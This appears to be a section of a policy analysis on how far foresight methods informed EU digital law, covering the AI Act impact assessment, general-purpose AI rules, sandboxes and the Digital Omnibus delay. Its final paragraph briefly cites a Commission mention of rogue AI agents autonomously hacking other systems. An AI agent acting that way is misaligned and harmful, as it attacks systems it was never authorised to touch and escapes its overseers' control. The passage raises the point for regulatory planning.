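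The word "foresight" does not appear in the Communication or the two annexes, the European Commission's *Regulatory Deep Cleaning Action Plan* (2026) and *Single market focus areas for enforcement* (2026). The closest passage is in a section on future-proof rules, where the Commission wants laws to "embed anticipatory and long-term considerations". The section then covers reviewing laws as circumstances change and sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date.

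These are reasonable ways to deal with uncertainty, and sometimes better than prediction. But they correct a law only after something has changed, and they help little with decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as building reservoirs. The Commission also uses "stress-testing" to mean screening existing laws for outdated provisions, overlaps and unnecessary burdens, which is different from testing a law against several futures.

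The matrix could help or hurt foresight, depending on when staff fill it in. If they hold a megatrends workshop first, they can learn that an effect which looks minor today deserves close study. If they begin with the effects they already consider significant, they may exclude unexpected ones before anyone has looked for them. The JRC advises holding the workshop before the external study begins, but it would therefore need to take place even earlier, before staff fill in the matrix.

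Critics have focused on urgency and scrutiny. The EEB's *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026), from a federation of environmental groups, welcomes some of the streamlining but warns that defining urgency could entrench political shortcuts. The warning seems fair, because one of the Commission's criteria is a "political context creating a need for urgent action", which could cover almost any proposal its leaders want adopted quickly. The Good Lobby (2026), which campaigns for more equal access to policymakers, objects that the reform does not strengthen the Board's independence or mandate. The Board will see more files, but it will not be able to give negative opinions on the additional ones.

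Others besides campaigners have criticised the Commission. Saravakos (2026), writing from a liberal, pro-market think tank in Greece, argues in *Speed Over Substance* that the Commission has misdiagnosed the problems of EU law-making. In May, the European Affairs Committee of the Danish Parliament (2026) complained to Valdis Dombrovskis, the responsible Commissioner, that impact assessments were not used enough.

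The Commission has, however, promised to assess more proposals, have the Board review urgent ones where feasible, and report every exemption in the memorandum attached to the proposal. A shorter impact assessment is better than none, even without foresight, and staff could choose to use foresight in it.

The Commission has started to apply the new approach and will phase it in until it has revised the guidelines, the toolbox and the templates for impact assessments and evaluations. At the end of August 2026, its website still listed the old versions, so Tool #20 remained in place. The revised templates may matter more for foresight than the revised toolbox, because officials have to fill in a template for every impact assessment but can leave Tool #20 unread.

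## Has foresight shaped EU digital and AI law?

The 2021 commitment covers policy areas in rapid structural change, and few fit that description better than digital law. The JRC also lists "Faster technological change and hyperconnectivity" among its 14 megatrends. An official who followed Tool #20 for a digital proposal would build that megatrend into the baseline and check whether each option would still work if the technology developed differently, for example if hundreds of competing products came to depend on one supplier's software.

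### The AI Act's impact assessment

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, eight days before the Better Regulation Communication and seven months before Tool #20, so its staff can't be faulted for not using the tool. The impact assessment is a good record of how they dealt with a fast-changing technology without it.

The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, and left most others to voluntary codes. According to Renda and colleagues, the Commission expected high-risk uses to make up at most 10% of AI applications.

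The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) devotes half a page to how the problem would evolve. Staff expected companies to publish more and more unenforceable ethical principles. They expected untrustworthy products to follow, and thought the public might turn against AI altogether. They also mentioned two alternatives. Technical progress on transparency and fairness might ease the problem, or consumers might, after enough incidents, choose companies with a good record, which would favour large firms. Staff could have developed these into scenarios, but gave each only a sentence or two.

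The baseline also mixes forecasting with something more imaginative. It describes a future without a specific AI law, in which the EU keeps revising its product safety rules and encouraging voluntary codes. Staff cited forecasts that the EU AI market would be worth between €32 billion and €66 billion in 2025. Despite this wide range, all the forecasters had assumed that AI would develop unopposed.

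The Commission questioned that assumption in the baseline's best piece of forward thinking. In March 2020 a forecaster predicted that the facial recognition market would grow by 14.5% a year until 2027. Three months later, after claims that the technology was discriminatory, IBM stopped selling it, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. Staff concluded that other uses of AI could face similar backlashes.

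This is close to what a scenario exercise is for, but it covers only how the public reacts to AI. In the baseline, the technology spreads to more sectors but does not change in kind. The market forecasts stop in 2025, before most of the Act was due to apply. Some of the wider economic estimates run to 2030, still short of the 10 to 20 years that the JRC suggests. Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues (2025), in *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments*, describe a longer horizon as the purpose of adding foresight.

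Renda and colleagues state that nobody carried out foresight for the Act at that time. The external study behind the impact assessment did include assumptions about the future AI market, which were needed to estimate costs. Andrea Renda, who discloses that he led that study, is well placed to know what work was done but is a less independent judge of its quality.

### The rules on general-purpose AI

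A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on them during the negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act*, and the final law of July 2024 regulates them by their capabilities.

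The chapter on general-purpose models did not exist when the 2021 impact assessment was written, so the assessment gave legislators no comparison of options for these models and no estimate of what such rules would cost. Renda and colleagues add that the chapter appears to depart from the Commission's original intention to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

The Commission already had some of the necessary information. In its assessment, it called AI an "emerging general-purpose technology" and noted that advanced models worked with billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. But it used this point to argue that companies needed a single European market to grow in. Staff also widened an international definition of AI to cover generated content such as deepfakes. OpenAI had presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020.

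A scenario could have been useful without predicting ChatGPT if it had imagined thousands of products that all relied on a few models made by other companies. Suppose a small firm uses such a model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the proposal, the firm would be the provider of a high-risk system and would be responsible for its data, accuracy and robustness. The model's maker would hold much of the information the firm needed, but might have no high-risk duties because the model had no particular purpose.

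The scenario might also have changed how the options compared. The Commission considered five, from a voluntary label to binding rules for every AI system. Binding rules for every system look wasteful if most systems serve one purpose, because they burden harmless software. They look somewhat better if a few models underlie most products, because they could reach the makers of those models. A sixth option, with separate duties for makers of general models, would have been an obvious result of Step C, in which staff try to fix the weaknesses they have found.

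This argument relies on hindsight. A workshop in 2020 might equally have focused on driverless cars or a collapse in AI investment, and no legislator can write rules for every possible future. The default method in Tool #20 would probably not have helped much, because "faster technological change" is too broad to point to language models. Horizon scanning would have been more suitable.

On balance, it was hard to foresee how fast these models would spread, and blaming the Commission for missing it would be hindsight. The gap in how duties were allocated was easier to find. A stress test of who would be responsible when one company builds on another's model would have had a fair chance of exposing it. The final law did not contain the gap, but only because the negotiations lasted long enough for legislators to notice it.

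### Lists, reviews and sandboxes

The Commission responded to uncertainty mainly by making parts of the AI Act easy to change. It put the list of high-risk uses in an annex, which can grow without a full legislative procedure. It must also evaluate the Act regularly and assess whether it is still relevant. Renda and colleagues regard the amendable lists as good practice.

An amendable list works well for a new use of a familiar kind of system. It would not have solved the problem of general-purpose models, because such a model is not a use. It also did not help with new bans. Members of the European Parliament had to amend the Act itself to ban "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. They approved the ban in June 2026, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

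The third device is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new AI system for a limited time under the supervision of a public authority. The company follows an agreed plan, and the law continues to apply. If a serious risk to safety or fundamental rights appears, the company must correct it at once or stop the test. The authority gives the company guidance on how to comply and learns about emerging risks, and the Commission can use the evidence to update the list of high-risk uses.

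A sandbox could therefore serve as a modest form of horizon scanning, based on real products rather than expert opinion, though so far this is mostly a hope. Renda and colleagues find the few existing cases, for example in Spain, "not very reassuring" as a way to test compliance with the Act. Under the current timetable, each member state should have at least one sandbox running by August 2027, more than six years after the proposal. Participation is also voluntary, and the makers of the most disruptive products may see little reason to join.

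Legislators still need foresight when they use these devices, because they need some idea of what might change to decide which parts of a law should be easy to amend. In the AI Act, they could quickly amend the list of uses, but the more important change was in the structure of the industry.

### Digital proposals after Tool #20

The foresight tool was available from November 2021, before the Commission made three major digital proposals in 2022: the Data Act, on access to data from connected products; the Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of software and connected devices; and the Interoperable Europe Act, on linking the digital services of public administrations.

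None of the three is among the 17 impact assessments from their sample that Renda and colleagues give as examples when they discuss foresight. Eight of the 17 are on transport, and none is on AI, data or cybersecurity. The closest to a digital file is the proposal on information services for inland shipping. This is only weak evidence that digital impact assessments did not use foresight, because Renda and colleagues were choosing illustrations. The omission is still surprising, because they count digital and data law among the areas where innovation matters most.

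They found that horizon scanning is almost absent in general, which probably matters more for digital law than for most other fields. Transport officials can learn a good deal about the 2030s from population and fuel price projections, but officials working on software have no comparable projections, and the most important product of the next decade may still be a research prototype.

Officials working on digital policy seem to prefer adaptable laws. Sandboxes, pilot schemes and experimentation clauses appear in about 10–15% of all impact assessments in the sample, mainly those on digital, financial and emerging technologies.

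The Joint Research Centre (JRC) has supplied expertise for AI law, but not necessarily foresight. For the AI Act, the Commission drew on a JRC report about how to define AI. The JRC's foresight page lists four flagship publications and projects: the Strategic Foresight Reports, a study of unexpected risks, a project that supports the European Innovation Council, and an exercise on digital technology in farming. None has AI in its title. The farming exercise covers a digital subject in depth, but it is more useful for agricultural policy than for a law on AI. The other three may well deal with AI, but a department drafting an AI law would still have to extract what it needed.

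### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the EU's digital laws before some of them had fully taken effect. The Digital Omnibus consists of two proposals, one on data and cybersecurity and one on the AI Act. Neither had an impact assessment. In the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the Commission proposed, among other things, to:

- postpone the rules for high-risk systems
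- replace companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty on governments and the Commission to promote such knowledge
- end the registration of systems that are used in high-risk areas but that their providers consider not to be high-risk
- give its own AI Office more supervisory power

The Commission justified the procedure by calling the amendments "technical in nature" and arguing that there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare. Instead, it published a staff working document on the reasons for the changes, their expected savings and stakeholders' views. Renda and colleagues describe this document as detailed and list a cost-benefit analysis, a qualitative assessment and earlier evaluations among its contents, but their list does not include foresight. They accept the Commission's justification as consistent with Better Regulation principles.

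Niestadt (2026) is more sceptical in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, and cites the toolbox rule that a choice between alternatives calls for an impact assessment. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the changes are substantive and that the Commission did not properly assess them. The Jacques Delors Centre makes the same objections in *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*.

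The critics are right that the Commission had options. The change to the staff training duty accounts for €222.75 million of the estimated savings, more than half of the total. The Commission could have kept that duty, limited it to high-risk systems or exempted small companies, a political choice between options with different effects.

The postponement is an even clearer case, and well suited to foresight. The high-risk rules rely on technical standards, because companies that meet the standards are presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025. They had published one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

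The Commission proposed applying the rules for listed high-risk uses six months after it confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, wanted that date to be fixed. Some civil society groups opposed any delay. The table compares these three options under three possible futures.

| When the Commission confirms that standards or tools are ready | No delay | Commission's proposal | Fixed date |
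|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Rules apply in August 2026, five months too early | Rules apply on 1 July 2027 | Rules apply on 2 December 2027, five months later than necessary |
| 1 October 2027 | Rules apply 14 months too early | Rules apply on 2 December 2027, after two months' notice | Same as the Commission's proposal |
| Not before 2028 | Rules apply without standards or tools | Rules apply in December 2027 without standards or tools | Same as the Commission's proposal |

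The exercise takes a few minutes and shows that the Commission's more complicated solution differs from a fixed date only if the Commission confirms before June 2027 that the tools are ready. In the worst case, both solutions bring back the problem that the Omnibus was meant to solve. A DG that had seen this could have added a fourth option, such as simpler interim requirements for companies that still have no standards to follow. The current timetable sets 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the latest possible dates under the Commission's proposal.

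The Commission did have reason to hurry. The main high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, less than nine months after the proposal. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Council gave its final approval only at the end of June. A full impact assessment in the autumn of 2025 might have made the proposal too late to be useful. But the first deadline for the standards had already passed that April. Late standards were much easier to foresee than ChatGPT, and a contingency plan from 2021 would have given the Commission a starting point.

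The original cost estimates also needed correction. In 2021 the Commission put companies' maximum compliance costs and administrative burden at €10,000. According to Niestadt, its staff acknowledged in 2025 that several of the costs could be higher. For the new proposal, the Commission relied mainly on internal analysis and on consultations, including 513 responses to a call for evidence and a "reality check" in which companies described their experience with the rules. That experience helps identify unnecessary paperwork but is a poor guide to what AI systems will be able to do in 2030.

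The next opportunity to apply foresight is the fitness check of the EU's digital laws, which falls under the 2021 promise to consider long-term relevance. The Commission consulted the public on it until March 2026. In its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), the Commission also announces further digital simplification and promises to base new initiatives on its reformed Better Regulation rules.

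The same document mentions "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the recent shocks to the EU. In 2021 the Commission listed autonomous behaviour as one of five characteristics that make AI hard to control, but it did not develop this into a scenario. In the fitness check, staff could examine which digital laws would still work if such agents became common, and who would be responsible for the damage they caused.
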